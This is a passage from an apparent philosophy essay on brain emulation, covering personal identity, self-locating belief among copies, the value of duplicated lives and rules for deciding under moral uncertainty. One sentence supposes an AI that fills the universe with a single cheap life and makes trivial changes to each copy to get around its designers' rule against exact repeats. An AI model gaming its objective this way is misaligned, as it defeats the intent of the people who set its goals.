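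The first step compares this instantaneous replacement with a scan, which differs most obviously in distance. Corabi and Schneider had objected that uploading would require a person to jump from brain to computer without passing through the space between. Wiley and Koene answer that replacement in the head also involves jumps, since each device sits 10 to 100 micrometres from its neuron. Across 86 billion neurons, the jumps add up to at least 860 kilometres. If short jumps preserve identity and long ones do not, there must be either a cutoff distance or a range of distances over which the result is partly Ruth and partly a new person. Either seems arbitrary when the finished brains are exactly alike.

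The second step compares instantaneous with gradual replacement, which differ in speed. Even a gradual procedure lasting 100 days would have to replace about 10,000 neurons a second, and one lasting a day would replace a million. Again, there is no obvious rate at which survival should turn into death. So we should either accept both gradual replacement and the scan as survival or reject both. Wiley and Koene favour accepting both.

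The argument succeeds if psychological continuity is what counts, because neither distance nor speed affects it. It is weaker against the view that identity depends on the body. Identical products can have different histories, and identity over time may depend on history, just as a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery. A choir that replaces one singer a year can remain the same choir for a century, while one that replaced all its singers at once would probably be a new choir with an old name. Nobody can state the exact rate of turnover that separates the two cases, but that doesn't show there is no difference. Someone who thinks of brains this way can favour gradual replacement without contradicting themselves, but they have to explain why it should matter to Ruth that her brain persisted in this sense if her mind would be the same either way.

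A person who is unsure which theory is right can have a reason to prefer gradual replacement. Ruth survives it on every view in the table on which she definitely survives a destructive scan, and on at least one other. Suppose somebody gives a credence of 0.2 to bodily views that allow new parts, and thinks that all the other views treat the two procedures alike. Their credence that Ruth survives should then be 0.2 higher for gradual replacement. That is an advantage only if both procedures work, and gradual replacement is harder to engineer.

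### States that cannot be copied

All four cases assume that a scan can capture whatever makes Ruth the person she is. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson questioned this in a 2013 essay, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. According to quantum mechanics, no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof is short. Let s be the overlap between two states, a number from 0 (perfectly distinguishable) to 1 (identical). Physical processes of the relevant kind leave overlaps unchanged, but copying both states would change their overlap from s to s². A machine that copied both would therefore need

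s = s²,

which is true only if s is 0 or 1. So no machine can copy every state it might meet.

Aaronson suggested that the firing of neurons might sometimes depend on such states, for instance through the opening of an ion channel. If Ruth's identity also depended on them, nobody could make a second Ruth, and the puzzles about branching would never arise. Quantum teleportation can transfer an unknown quantum state from one place to another, but only by destroying the original. Such a person might be able to travel this way but could not be duplicated. Aaronson offered this as an open possibility, mainly in discussing free will and whether a machine could predict a person's actions.

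Quantum states are more plausibly relevant to predicting what Ruth will do than to whether an emulation would be her. An emulation at levels 4 to 6 ignores them, and if its behaviour differs from Ruth's by no more than the brain's own noise would cause, then those states do little to make her recognisable. They also change constantly in a warm brain, yet Ruth still wakes up each morning as herself. Anyone who ties her identity to them has to explain which ones matter and how she survives losing the rest.

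### How far society decides

Bamford and Danaher argue that personal identity is in large part a social construct. They separate two questions about the emulation. The third-person question is whether others should treat it as Ruth, and collective belief largely settles this, just as it settles who is prime minister. The first-person question is whether Ruth herself continues. They think society also shapes the answer to this question, because people form their sense of self from what others tell them and from memories that others keep for them. One man with severe amnesia resumed his old identity with his family's help, but another, whom nobody recognised, had to build a new one.

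Bamford and Danaher's main example is the Dalai Lama. Tibetan Buddhists identify a child as the reincarnation of the previous Dalai Lama, and monks then teach him his predecessor's traditions and stories. He comes to think of himself as the same person, and his society agrees. Without asking readers to believe in reincarnation, Bamford and Danaher use the case to show that a transfer can succeed socially without any technology. They infer that an emulation's success will depend on what makes it credible. Gradual replacement may be more credible because it avoids a gap in time and a sudden change of body. Decades in storage would make acceptance harder, since friends would have mourned and moved on.

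This theory is persuasive as a forecast of how people will treat emulations, but as an account of whether Ruth survives, it has consequences that are difficult to believe. If her neighbours accepted the emulation as Ruth and her brother did not, there would be no single answer to whether she had survived, and a successful advertising campaign could later make it true that she had. The Dalai Lama example can also count against the theory, because most people outside the tradition will conclude that a whole society can agree on an identity and be mistaken. One of the two authors holds that there are only beliefs about identity and no objective truth, while the other suspects that the social account misses something important.

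### What philosophers answer

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a late-2020 survey that 1,785 of 7,685 invited philosophers completed. One question was about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter. Another was about mind uploading, which the survey described as a brain "replaced by digital emulation". The figures combine respondents who accept an answer with those who lean towards it.

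| Question | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

Among those who chose either survival or death, 47% expected the traveller to survive the teletransporter and 34% expected survival by uploading. Part of that gap probably comes from doubts about C. The teletransporter produces a living body, which nearly everyone would expect to be conscious. But a philosopher who thinks that no computer can be conscious will call uploading death whatever she believes about identity. So the 27.5% is not an estimate of I given F and C. Like the neuroscientists' 22%, it is also a share of people rather than a probability.

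The samples also differ. All respondents received the teletransporter question, but only a random sixth of them, about 300 people, were assigned the uploading question. Most of the other answers to the uploading question came from respondents who chose to do extra questions.

Some answers suggest that the standard labels for views of personal identity don't predict much. In the same survey, 705 respondents favoured a psychological view, but only 555 said that a person survives the teletransporter. At least 150 therefore favoured a psychological view without saying that the traveller survives. Some may have skipped the question, and others may believe that psychological continuity preserves identity only when it has its normal cause.

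Such judgments may also depend on how a case is described. In 1970 Bernard Williams described essentially the same procedure in two ways. In the first, a machine exchanges two people's memories and characters, and they seem to have swapped bodies. In the second, somebody tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, after erasing your memories and giving you another person's, and it seems natural to be afraid. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* considers whether cognitive biases produce judgments like these, which would be at least an initial reason to distrust them. The survey's wording could have influenced answers in a similar way, since "replaced" already suggests that the original brain is lost.

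### Uncertainty when there may be no fact

Parfit thought that some questions about identity are empty. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later a few of its members start another with the same name and rules. Someone who knows this has nothing left to learn about whether it is the same club. If people are like clubs, then once Ruth knows that the emulation will work, that it will be conscious and how it will be made from her brain, she has nothing left to learn about whether it will be her.

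A credence of 0.4 in I might then reflect some remaining belief in a further fact. It might instead reflect doubt about how English speakers use the phrase "same person", which should not trouble anyone who is afraid of dying. Or it might reflect doubt about how much Ruth should care about the emulation's future. Sandberg and Bostrom's rung 6c, personal identity emulation, already concerns this last kind of doubt.

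A simple formula separates the two doubts that matter to her:

V = p × q + (1 − p) × w.

Here p is Ruth's credence that there is a deep fact about identity, and q is her credence that, if so, the emulation would be her. The weight w is how much she should care about the emulation's future if there is no such fact, on a scale where 1 is as much as she should then care about her own tomorrow. With invented values of 0.3 for p, 0.2 for q and 0.8 for w,

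V = 0.06 + 0.56 = 0.62.

V combines a probability with a degree of concern, so it is not the probability that Ruth survives. Calculating it also requires assuming that concern under one theory can be weighed against concern under another, which is disputed. V does show where the disagreement lies, because raising w from 0 to 1 with p and q fixed raises V from 0.06 to 0.76. Somebody who doubts that there is a deep fact should therefore spend more time on w than on the metaphysics.

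Whether Ruth can be *uncertain* about w depends on whether there are facts about what people have reason to care about. If there are, she can be wrong about them, and her doubt resembles moral uncertainty. If w depends only on what she would value after careful thought, she is more undecided than ignorant. She might care mostly that her daughter has a mother and that somebody finishes her work, and set w near 1. Another woman with the same factual beliefs might care about the life of her particular body and set w near 0.

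People can also set w at 1 while holding different views of survival. If there is no deep fact about whether the emulation is Ruth, there is also none about whether the woman who wakes in her bed tomorrow is Ruth. Parfit found this consoling and said that it made him less concerned about his own death. Someone else could conclude that she has no special reason to care about her own future. Parfit could set w at 1 because being emulated is as good as living on, and she could do so because living on was never worth as much as she had thought.

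## What copying does to expectations and to moral counting

In a hypothetical case, Ruth has a scan that leaves her brain unharmed, and technicians start nine emulations from it. The emulations work and are conscious, and Ruth knew the whole plan beforehand. All ten wake at the same moment, in rooms that look, sound and smell alike. Each remembers lying down for the scan and wonders whether she is the original, the woman with the biological brain. The natural answer to this self-locating uncertainty is for each to have a credence of 1/10 that she is.

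### Dr Evil and the principle of indifference

Elga gave a well-known argument for that answer in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr Evil, safe in a fortress on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him. The duplicate is reading the same message in a replica of the fortress, and the Force will torture him if he does not surrender within ten minutes. Dr Evil knows that the Force never misleads anyone. Elga concludes that he should think it just as likely that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr Evil, and that he should surrender.

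Under Elga's principle, similar predicaments deserve equal credence. A predicament is a complete way the world could be, together with who one is in it and what time it is. Two predicaments are similar if they belong to the same world and feel exactly alike from the inside. Ruth therefore need not take seriously the idea that she is a brain in a vat dreaming of a hospital, because that would be a different world.

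For the same reason, the principle does not tell her how likely it is that the other nine are conscious. Suppose her credence in this is only 0.6. If they are not conscious, nobody but the original is wondering anything. So if waking up leaves the 0.6 unchanged, her credence in being the original is

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46.

A rule that favoured worlds with more subjects would lower this to about 0.16. Elga's principle does not choose between the two figures.

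His argument for the principle uses a coin. Researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. The result affects nothing. Elga claims that when Al wakes:

1. His credence in heads should be 0.1.
2. It should still be 0.1 on the assumption that he is Al, because the coin has nothing to do with who he is.
3. It should also be 0.1 on the assumption that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al, *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

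Claims 2 and 3 can both be true only if "tails, and I am Al" has the same credence as "tails, and I am the duplicate". Tails has a total credence of 0.9, so each gets 0.45. By claim 2, "heads, and I am Al" then gets 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for "heads, and I am the duplicate". Al's credence in being Al is therefore 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. The same reasoning applies to any two of the ten Ruths, so each should have a credence of 1/10 in being the original.

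Elga supports claim 3, the controversial one, with a variant in which the coin toss determines who wakes. If it lands heads, Al wakes and the duplicate stays in a coma, and if tails, the reverse happens. Whoever wakes knows what claim 3 assumes. Elga thinks that person has learned nothing about the coin, and so should keep a credence of 0.1 in heads.

Elga has a convincing reply to the objection that Al should conclude from his memories that he is Al. If that were right, whoever wakes should be confident that he is Al and that the coin landed heads, even though everyone knew that tails was nine times as likely. The reply also applies to the ten Ruths, who all have the same memories.

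### Weatherson's objection

Weatherson (2005) argues in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same definite probability, but nobody has good reason to assign definite probabilities to the price of copper in twenty years. Weatherson thinks that ignorance about who one is resembles ignorance about copper. Symmetry requires Al to treat the two possibilities alike, but he can do this just as well by giving each a range from 0.2 to 0.8 as by giving each 0.5.

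Weatherson therefore rejects the step with the coma. When Al wakes, he knows that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, so if his credence about who he is is vague, his credence about the coin becomes vague too. Weatherson compares this to a horse race. Jane knows nothing about horses, but she knows that Mack picked his horse by rolling a fair die. When she hears Mack celebrating, she learns that the die landed 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Her credence that the die landed 2 can then become as vague as her opinion about whether horse 2 won.

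A short calculation shows how much the coma step assumes. Let *a* be the credence Al would have in being Al if both men woke. If he then learns that only one of them woke, and the coin decided which, his credence in heads becomes

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)).

This equals 0.1 only if *a* is 0.5. If *a* is 0.7, it is about 0.21. Anyone who insists on 0.1 is therefore insisting on indifference. Elga can reasonably reply that the coin's known chance is a firmer starting point than any opinion about who one is, but someone who shares Weatherson's doubts need not agree.

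Weatherson also describes a woman with infinitely many duplicates. Under indifference, her credence in having any particular serial number is zero, although she is certain to have one. He shows that a similar problem can arise even when the possibility of infinitely many copies has probability zero. These cases count against indifference as a universal principle, but they give little reason to reject it for ten women in ten rooms.

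Betting gives Ruth a practical reason to use 1/10. Suppose each of the ten can buy a ticket that pays $100 if she is the original. At $20 a ticket, they would spend $200 between them and win $100. They would break even at $10 a ticket. If they care equally about one another's money, they should bet as if their credence were 1/10, even if Weatherson is right that they don't have to hold that credence.

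Elga is uneasy about one consequence. Dr Evil could have protected himself by filling his fortress with hundreds of brains in the same state of mind as his, each to be tortured if it surrendered. The Force could have responded by creating thousands. Emulation would make such a race much cheaper, because each side would only need to buy more computers.

### What Ruth should expect before the scan

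The evening before the scan, Ruth knows who she is and everything that will happen. One woman will wake with the old brain and nine on computers. Ruth seems to have nothing left to be uncertain about, yet all ten will be uncertain which one they are when they wake. Elga's account explains how this uncertainty can arise without anyone forgetting a fact about the world, because only one person is in Ruth's state of mind before the scan and ten are afterwards.

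Philosophers of physics have a similar problem. In the Everett, or "many worlds", interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch, and the observer branches too. Belnap and Müller discuss the "incoherence problem" this creates for ordinary talk of uncertainty in *Branching with Uncertain Semantics*.

In *Branching and Uncertainty*, Saunders and Wallace (2008) answer that the observer is uncertain after all, because she can't say in advance which branch is hers. *Chance in the Everett interpretation* (2016) adds that branching plays the main roles of chance, including its role in uncertainty. This idea fits Lewis's view that ten people share Ruth's body before the scan. Each of them could then wonder which of the ten she is.

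But their one shared thought, "Which one will I be?", does not refer to any one of them in particular. Tappenden (2008), in *Saunders and Wallace on Everett and Lewis*, objects that the proposal depends on an assumption that looks harmless but is questionable. Tappenden (2010), in *Varieties of Divergence*, allows that an observer could be uncertain if the worlds were separate all along and merely alike until the measurement. This would not help Ruth, because before the scan there is only one hospital and one Ruth.

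Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, denies that there is any uncertainty beforehand. The observer should feel that she knows exactly what will happen, including what will happen to her. The numbers that look like probabilities measure how much she cares about each future branch. For Ruth, the value of an option would be

V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₁₀u₁₀,

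where each *u* is how well one successor fares and each *w* is how much Ruth cares about that successor. This has the same form as expected value, so Ruth could make the same decisions without being ignorant of anything.

In quantum mechanics, each branch has a squared amplitude, and Greaves argues that people should care about branches in proportion to it. Emulations have no equivalent quantity, so Ruth could divide her concern equally among the ten or give most of it to the woman with the old brain. She might also not divide it at all, just as a mother of ten does not love each child a tenth as much as she would love an only child.

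The question may also have no answer. When Ruth asks "What will I experience tomorrow?", she assumes that exactly one of the futures is hers. If, as Parfit thought, identity is not what matters, she can list the ten futures without having any credence about which one is hers. She would still have to decide how to treat all ten.

### Paying to spare one of ten from pain

Suppose emulation number 4 will go through an hour of severe pain soon after waking unless Ruth pays the technicians today. Ruth would pay up to $1,000 to avoid such an hour if it were certain, and up to $100 if the risk were 10%. She would otherwise spend the money on herself before the scan, so paying costs her successors nothing. The table shows the most she would pay, both in this case and if the technicians also start ninety more emulations, all of them comfortable.

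| Ruth's view | Ten successors | A hundred successors |
|---|---|---|
| She is uncertain which she will be, with equal credences | $100 | $10 |
| She divides her concern equally among them | $100 | $10 |
| She cares about each as much as about her own future | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The question has no answer | What she would pay to spare someone so like her | The same |

Uncertainty and equally divided concern lead to the same price, so Greaves can drop the uncertainty without changing the decisions. Both prices fall tenfold when the comfortable emulations start, although number 4's hour is just as painful. This makes sense if Ruth faces a risk of being number 4, because that risk has fallen. But if she knows exactly what will happen and the only issue is how much she cares, starting ninety comfortable emulations seems a poor reason to care less about the one in pain.

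The total also changes if the decision waits until the ten have woken but the pain hasn't started. Each is then unsure whether she is number 4, and if each had her own money, she would pay up to $100 for the relief, making $1,000 in all. If Ruth divides her concern equally among her successors, she will value the relief at a tenth of what they will together. That is a reason not to divide it, at least when somebody will be in pain.

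### Whether a second run adds experience

For the first minutes after the scan, several emulations might run in exactly the same states. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view *Duplication* and the second *Unification*. This question is separate from personal identity, since one person might have two identical experiences at once.

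Bostrom defends Duplication partly by pointing to the consequences of Unification. Under Unification, torturing an emulation would add no pain to the world if an identical run had taken place elsewhere. The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state occurs somewhere by chance. Unification would then imply that nobody can ever cause or prevent pain.

Bruno, a contributor to a 2008 mailing-list discussion, called this wishful thinking. His complaint is fair if the number of experiences, like the number of planets, is a fact that doesn't depend on what would be good for ethics. But Bostrom suggests that the question of how many experiences there are gets part of its meaning from its consequences for ethics and evidence.

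His argument from evidence does not rely on moral judgements. Astronomers measure the temperature of the background radiation in space as about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers would read 3.1 by mistake, but correct readings would be far more common, which is why a reading of 2.7 is evidence of the true temperature. Under Unification, each exact experience occurs only once, however many brains have it. Correct readings would then be no more common than mistaken ones, so the measurement would not be evidence of the true temperature.

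Someone who thinks the universe is finite can set both arguments aside, but Unification remains strange. It implies that Ruth's brain could stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because a brain in a distant galaxy had already been in the same state. Duplication is much easier to believe, and it implies that N identical runs of a life contain N times the experience of one run.

### Degrees of experience

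Bostrom then asks when one experience becomes two. He imagines a conscious program running on a computer made of copper wires. Engineers split every wire and component lengthwise, insulate the halves and move them apart, leaving two computers. He says the experience becomes two when the halves are insulated, because only then could they carry different signals. If the engineers insulate one component at a time, a part of the experience doubles once the insulated section is large enough to support that part on its own.

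Suppose each logic gate in a computer has a 99% probability of giving the right output, and in one run every gate happens to do so. Gates with completely random outputs might produce the same signals by coincidence, but Bostrom thinks that this would not count as running the program. He finds a sharp boundary between the two cases implausible, so he proposes that a run in between can contain a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85. The experience would feel no different to the subject, but there would be less of it, in the sense in which there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do.

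Bostrom suggests that fractions would describe such cases more precisely than saying it is indeterminate whether the experience occurs. His account of whole duplicates does not depend on fractions, and it has practical consequences without them. On this account, if a company ran Ruth's emulation on two independent computers in case one failed, any pain would occur twice, but it would occur only once if the company just doubled each component and merged the outputs at every step.

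A critic could also use fractional amounts of experience to answer the fading qualia argument. As chips replaced Ruth's neurons, the amount of her experience could shrink while its quality stayed the same, so she would not be mistaken about the colours in front of her. But Bostrom's examples involve unreliable parts, while Chalmers's chips work perfectly, so the critic would need some other reason to think the amount would fall.

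### Kent's replicated lives

Twice as much experience may not be twice as valuable. In Kent's thought experiment, Alice, Bob and others are 21 and terminally ill, and technicians can just manage to scan them before they die. The technicians can then run one emulated life of Alice N times, or one emulated life for each of N different people. They can run the lives at the same time on different computers, or one after another. Every life is good, nobody outside observes it, and all of Alice's runs are identical.

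Kent finds no reason to prefer running copies in parallel to running them in series, assuming no catastrophe will interrupt a long series. Choosing between N identical copies of Alice and N different people is harder. If each life has value *V*, both options are worth N × V, and the Alices are cheaper to create because they need only one scan. Kent describes two intuitions that count against choosing the Alices. *Replication futility* is the view that N identical lives are worth no more than one, and *replication inferiority* is the weaker view that they are worth less than N different lives.

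Futility is compatible with Duplication, since someone can accept that the second run contains another experience and still think it adds nothing of value. Kent also considers a version closer to Unification, in which identical runs may be a single life if only information processing matters. One reason to think so is that we could regard a single computer as several by mentally dividing its wires. Bostrom's example answers this point, because an imaginary division doesn't let the halves work independently.

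The usual reason for diminishing value, that people tire of repeated goods such as oranges, does not support inferiority, because no Alice remembers the other runs and nobody is watching them. Fairness is a better reason, since giving Alice N lives leaves the other people with none. Kent also finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices would be as good as a billion different people, and says he would feel little extra gratitude for a second, identical copy of an added year of life. Parfit noticed that dividing in two would double his remaining years, yet judged it about as good as ordinary survival, which Kent reads as leaning towards futility.

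If one Alice differs from another only in briefly seeing a slightly different shade of red, that difference should hardly add the value of a whole extra life. An AI designed to fill the universe with good lives might find the one that needs the fewest resources to run and repeat it everywhere. If its designers told it to ignore exact repeats, it might make trivial changes to each one. The designers would need a measure of how different two lives are and a rule for how value depends on that difference.

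Kent has no such rule and offers no fully satisfactory answer. He also warns against using similarity to devalue people alive now, and suggests that any sensible measure of similarity may have to treat any two of them as infinitely different.

### A billion copies of ten people

The choice of rule makes an enormous difference when there are many copies. Suppose one good life is worth 1 and ten people each have 100 million identical lives. For replication inferiority, the table uses an invented rule under which *n* identical lives are worth the square root of *n*.

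| Rule | Ten people, one life each | Ten people, 100 million identical lives each | A billion different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every life counts fully | 10 | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Inferiority (square root) | 10 | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| Futility | 10 | 10 | 1 billion |

A world of copies of a few people need not look like the middle column. Copies with different jobs and friends would soon have different memories, and after some years their lives might differ as much as twins' lives do. It would be a mistake to judge them by the number of people originally scanned, because Kent's intuitions concern identical or nearly identical lives.

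Short repeated runs fit those intuitions better. A company might start the same saved copy of Ruth a million times, give it the same task in the same virtual room, and delete it each evening. One can reasonably doubt that a million such days, if pleasant, are worth a million times as much as one. But if the day is painful, Duplication implies a million painful days, and doubts about the value of repeating a good life are no reason to count fewer of them.

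## Rules for deciding when moral and metaphysical questions are open

Suppose a company owns Ruth's scan and wants to put emulations of her to work. Its directors can protect the emulations as persons or use them as tools, restarting and deleting them as convenient. Using conscious emulations as tools causes a moral loss of 100, in arbitrary units. Protecting unconscious ones causes a loss of 5, because the work takes longer and other people wait for the results. The other two outcomes cause no loss.

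Let *p* be the directors' credence that the emulations are conscious. The expected cost of using them is 100*p*, and the expected cost of protecting them is 5(1 − *p*). The two are equal when

100*p* = 5 − 5*p*, so *p* = 5/105 ≈ 0.048.

Protecting the emulations has the lower expected loss once the credence *p* exceeds about 4.8%. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so losses of 20 and 1 would give the same threshold. The directors already know that the emulations work, so *p* is their credence in C given F, for which the lowest illustrative total was 0.365. If they are a little more sceptical and set *p* at 0.3, using the emulations has an expected loss of 30, and protecting them has an expected loss of 3.5.

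This calculation assumes that both losses can be measured on the same scale and that the directors should base their choice on an average. Philosophers dispute both assumptions, and the dispute depends partly on what the directors are unsure about.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about morality

In a factual version of the case, the directors agree that it is wrong to use a conscious being as a tool, and have a credence of 0.3 that the emulations are conscious. In a moral version, they agree about what the emulations are like, but have a credence of 0.3 in a moral theory on which such beings deserve protection and 0.7 in one on which they don't.

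Which version is realistic depends on what consciousness is. Searle and supporters of integrated information theory think there is a fact about whether Ruth's emulation feels anything, even if no experiment could reveal it. Other philosophers think someone who knew exactly how the emulation worked would have nothing left to discover. For them, whether it is enough like a living brain to count as conscious is partly a question about what deserves concern. The same question arises for the patient in Mogensen's example, whose brain has been half replaced. If it is indeterminate whether she has an experience, more knowledge won't settle the question, but doctors still have to decide how to treat her.

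Many people will not know which kind of doubt they have. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, imagine Sophie, who is certain that she should not eat an animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is unsure what chickens experience or which attributes make something a person. MacAskill and colleagues think the answer should not affect whether she eats chicken. If it did, she might have good reason to spend a lot of effort finding out which kind of doubt she had, which they find bizarre. The effort would make more sense for the directors, because some rules give opposite answers in the two versions.

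Someone who has both doubts should multiply their credence that the emulations are conscious by their credence that conscious emulations deserve protection, and compare the product with 4.8%. If the first credence is 30%, using the emulations has the lower expected loss only if the second is below about 16%.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues extend expected value to moral doubt. An option's choiceworthiness under a moral theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. Its expected choiceworthiness is

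EC = c₁W₁ + c₂W₂ + …,

where each *c* is the credence in a theory and each *W* is the option's choiceworthiness under it. In the moral version, use scores −30 and protection −3.5, so the directors should protect the emulations, just as in the factual version.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that someone can assign a 30% chance to a basic moral claim even if the claim is necessarily true or necessarily false. They give the example of a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. The digit could not have been different, but someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for the bet. The same argument applies to functionalism, which is presumably either necessarily true or necessarily false.

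Maximising expected choiceworthiness can favour an option that is not the best under any theory. Suppose a doctor doesn't know which of two diseases a patient has. One drug cures the first disease but kills anyone with the second, another does the reverse, and a third almost cures both. She should prescribe the third, although she is certain that another drug would be better. The directors might have a similar option in limited protection, which costs 5 if the emulations deserve full protection and 1 if they deserve none. Its expected cost is

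0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2,

which is less than the 3.5 for full protection.

MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether people should give extra weight to bad outcomes instead of taking a plain average. In the example, the extra weight would lower the threshold for protection below 4.8%.

The 100 and the 5 are a bigger problem than the averaging. Both numbers come from a single moral view in the factual version, but from rival theories in the moral version. Gustafsson points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) that moral theories typically don't include a way to compare their values with those of other theories. Having some credence in each theory does not seem to commit anyone to such a comparison. Nissan-Rozen's *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) goes further and denies that these comparisons are meaningful.

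The directors don't need an exact rate. Let *k* be the value of one unit of loss under the protective theory, measured in the other theory's units. Protection has the lower expected cost if

0.3 × 100*k* > 0.7 × 5, which means *k* > 0.12, roughly.

They only need a reason to think that the rate is not lower than this, and they probably have one. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a woman who gives her family's welfare extra weight and begins to suspect that everyone counts equally. If she was moved by how arbitrary it is that these people are her family, she should conclude that strangers matter as much as she already thought her family did. Her reason for doubt helps determine how to compare the two views. Similarly, directors who already care about Ruth's pain, and wonder whether the same pain matters in an emulation, can measure it on the scale they use for Ruth. Theories that disagree about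 more than who counts, such as a theory of rights and a theory of total happiness, are harder to compare.

When values can't be compared across theories, MacAskill and colleagues would rescale each theory by the spread of its values. If the directors did this with only use and full protection as options, the difference between the options would become equally large under both theories. The credence of 0.7 would then outweigh the credence of 0.3, and the directors would use the emulations.

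### Following the favourite theory

Gustafsson and Torpman (2014) argued in *In defence of my favourite theory* that a morally conscientious person chooses an option permitted by the moral theory they find most credible. This rule needs no exchange rate between theories. In the moral version, the directors find it most credible that emulations deserve no protection, so the rule permits them to use emulations as tools, whether the loss from wrongful use would be 100 or 100,000.

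In the factual version, the same rule supports protecting the emulations. On the directors' favourite moral theory, conscious beings deserve protection, and any plausible theory of that kind also requires people to take account of factual risks. A 30% risk of a very serious wrong is a good reason to make a small sacrifice, even though the directors think the emulations are probably not conscious.

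MacAskill and colleagues object that the rule depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the directors notice that their 0.7 covers three views. They have a credence of 0.28 that only living things matter, 0.22 that only members of the human species do, and 0.2 that only beings with souls do. The protective theory, at 0.3, is now their favourite, so under the rule they have to protect the emulations, although 0.7 of their credence still counts against doing so.

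Gustafsson and Torpman proposed treating two theories as one only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which the theories differ. But almost any difference might matter, so this rule counts slightly different versions of a theory as separate theories. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, someone has a credence of 0.02 in one theory and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of another, and must follow the first even when all 98 versions agree against it. Gustafsson replies that arbitrary details are a weakness in a moral theory, so a bias against theories that come in many versions may be justified. Choosing whichever option is most likely to be permissible avoids the problem of how to count theories, but it still leads the directors to use the emulations and ignores how much is at stake.

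Gustafsson has since rejected the rule for a different reason. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories and is about to read a new argument that will raise one of them to 0.6. If it supports the first theory, she will have to choose between a safe option worth 4 under both theories and a risky one worth 5 under the first and 1 under the second. If it supports the second, she will face the same choice with the risky option's values reversed. Following her favourite theory, she will take the risky option either way. If the first theory is true, the chance that the argument will support it is 0.6, so the expected value of her plan is

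0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4,

compared with 4 for playing safe. The result is the same if the second theory is true. She therefore knows in advance that her plan is worse under every theory in which she has any credence. The argument never compares values across theories, so a defender can't escape it by rejecting such comparisons. Gustafsson shows that it also counts against choosing the option most likely to be permissible, and against rescaling theories by the spread of their values.

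### Bargaining between theories

A compromise between theories may avoid both problems. Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. He developed the idea with Toby Ord and offered it as a roughly correct metaphor.

In a simple majority vote between use and full protection, 70 of 100 delegates would choose use. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, prefer a voting rule under which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Full protection would then have a 30% chance, which gives both sides a reason to negotiate. In a vote, the delegates who favour full protection expect a loss of 70 and the others a loss of 1.5, each on their own scale. With limited protection, the losses would be 5 and 1, so both sides would prefer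 it to a vote.

Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the bargaining more exact in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, using a version of John Nash's solution from game theory. In its basic form, each party's gain is how much better it does than it would without an agreement, and the parties choose the option with the highest product of gains. Doubling one theory's units doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged, so no exchange rate between theories is needed.

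In 2019, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves found that a theory with a tiny credence is less likely to dominate decisions under bargaining than under expected choiceworthiness, but they tentatively judged bargaining the worse approach overall. In the published version, they leave open which is better, because one form of expected choiceworthiness, which sets the exchange rate between theories from the structure of each, also achieves much of what they had hoped bargaining would.

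*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes a kind of bargaining in which a person divides their resources among moral theories in proportion to their credence in each. The directors might spend 30% of a budget on whatever would help the emulations most if they matter. This method works better for dividing money than for choosing whether to use or protect the emulations, because protecting 30% of them and using the rest would still wrong most of them if they matter.

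Bargaining makes no difference in the factual version. All the delegates agree that conscious beings deserve protection, so they only have to weigh the risk that the emulations are conscious.

### Worst cases and enormous stakes

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Using the emulations could lead to a loss of 100 at worst, and protecting them to a loss of 5, so under maximin the directors should protect the emulations if there is any possibility that they are conscious. MacAskill and colleagues mention the view that maximin is right for someone who has no idea what credences to assign. The directors have some basis for assigning credences, since they have arguments for and against functionalism.

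Ignoring credences also has strange results. If nobody can completely rule out that a pocket calculator feels pain, maximin could require people to protect calculators. And if one director imagines a remote chance that protecting the emulations will delay a cure and cause a loss of 1,000, maximin switches from protecting the emulations to using them. In its moral version, maximin also requires the directors to compare losses across theories, so it doesn't avoid the exchange-rate problem.

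Expected choiceworthiness takes credences into account, but enormous stakes can outweigh very low credences. Suppose the directors have a credence of one in a million in a theory on which using an emulation as a tool is wrong by a billion units. This theory alone adds 1,000 units to the expected wrongness of use. If the wrongness is infinite, any credence above zero is enough to rule out use. But protection might be infinitely wrong on another theory, and the expected value would then be undefined.

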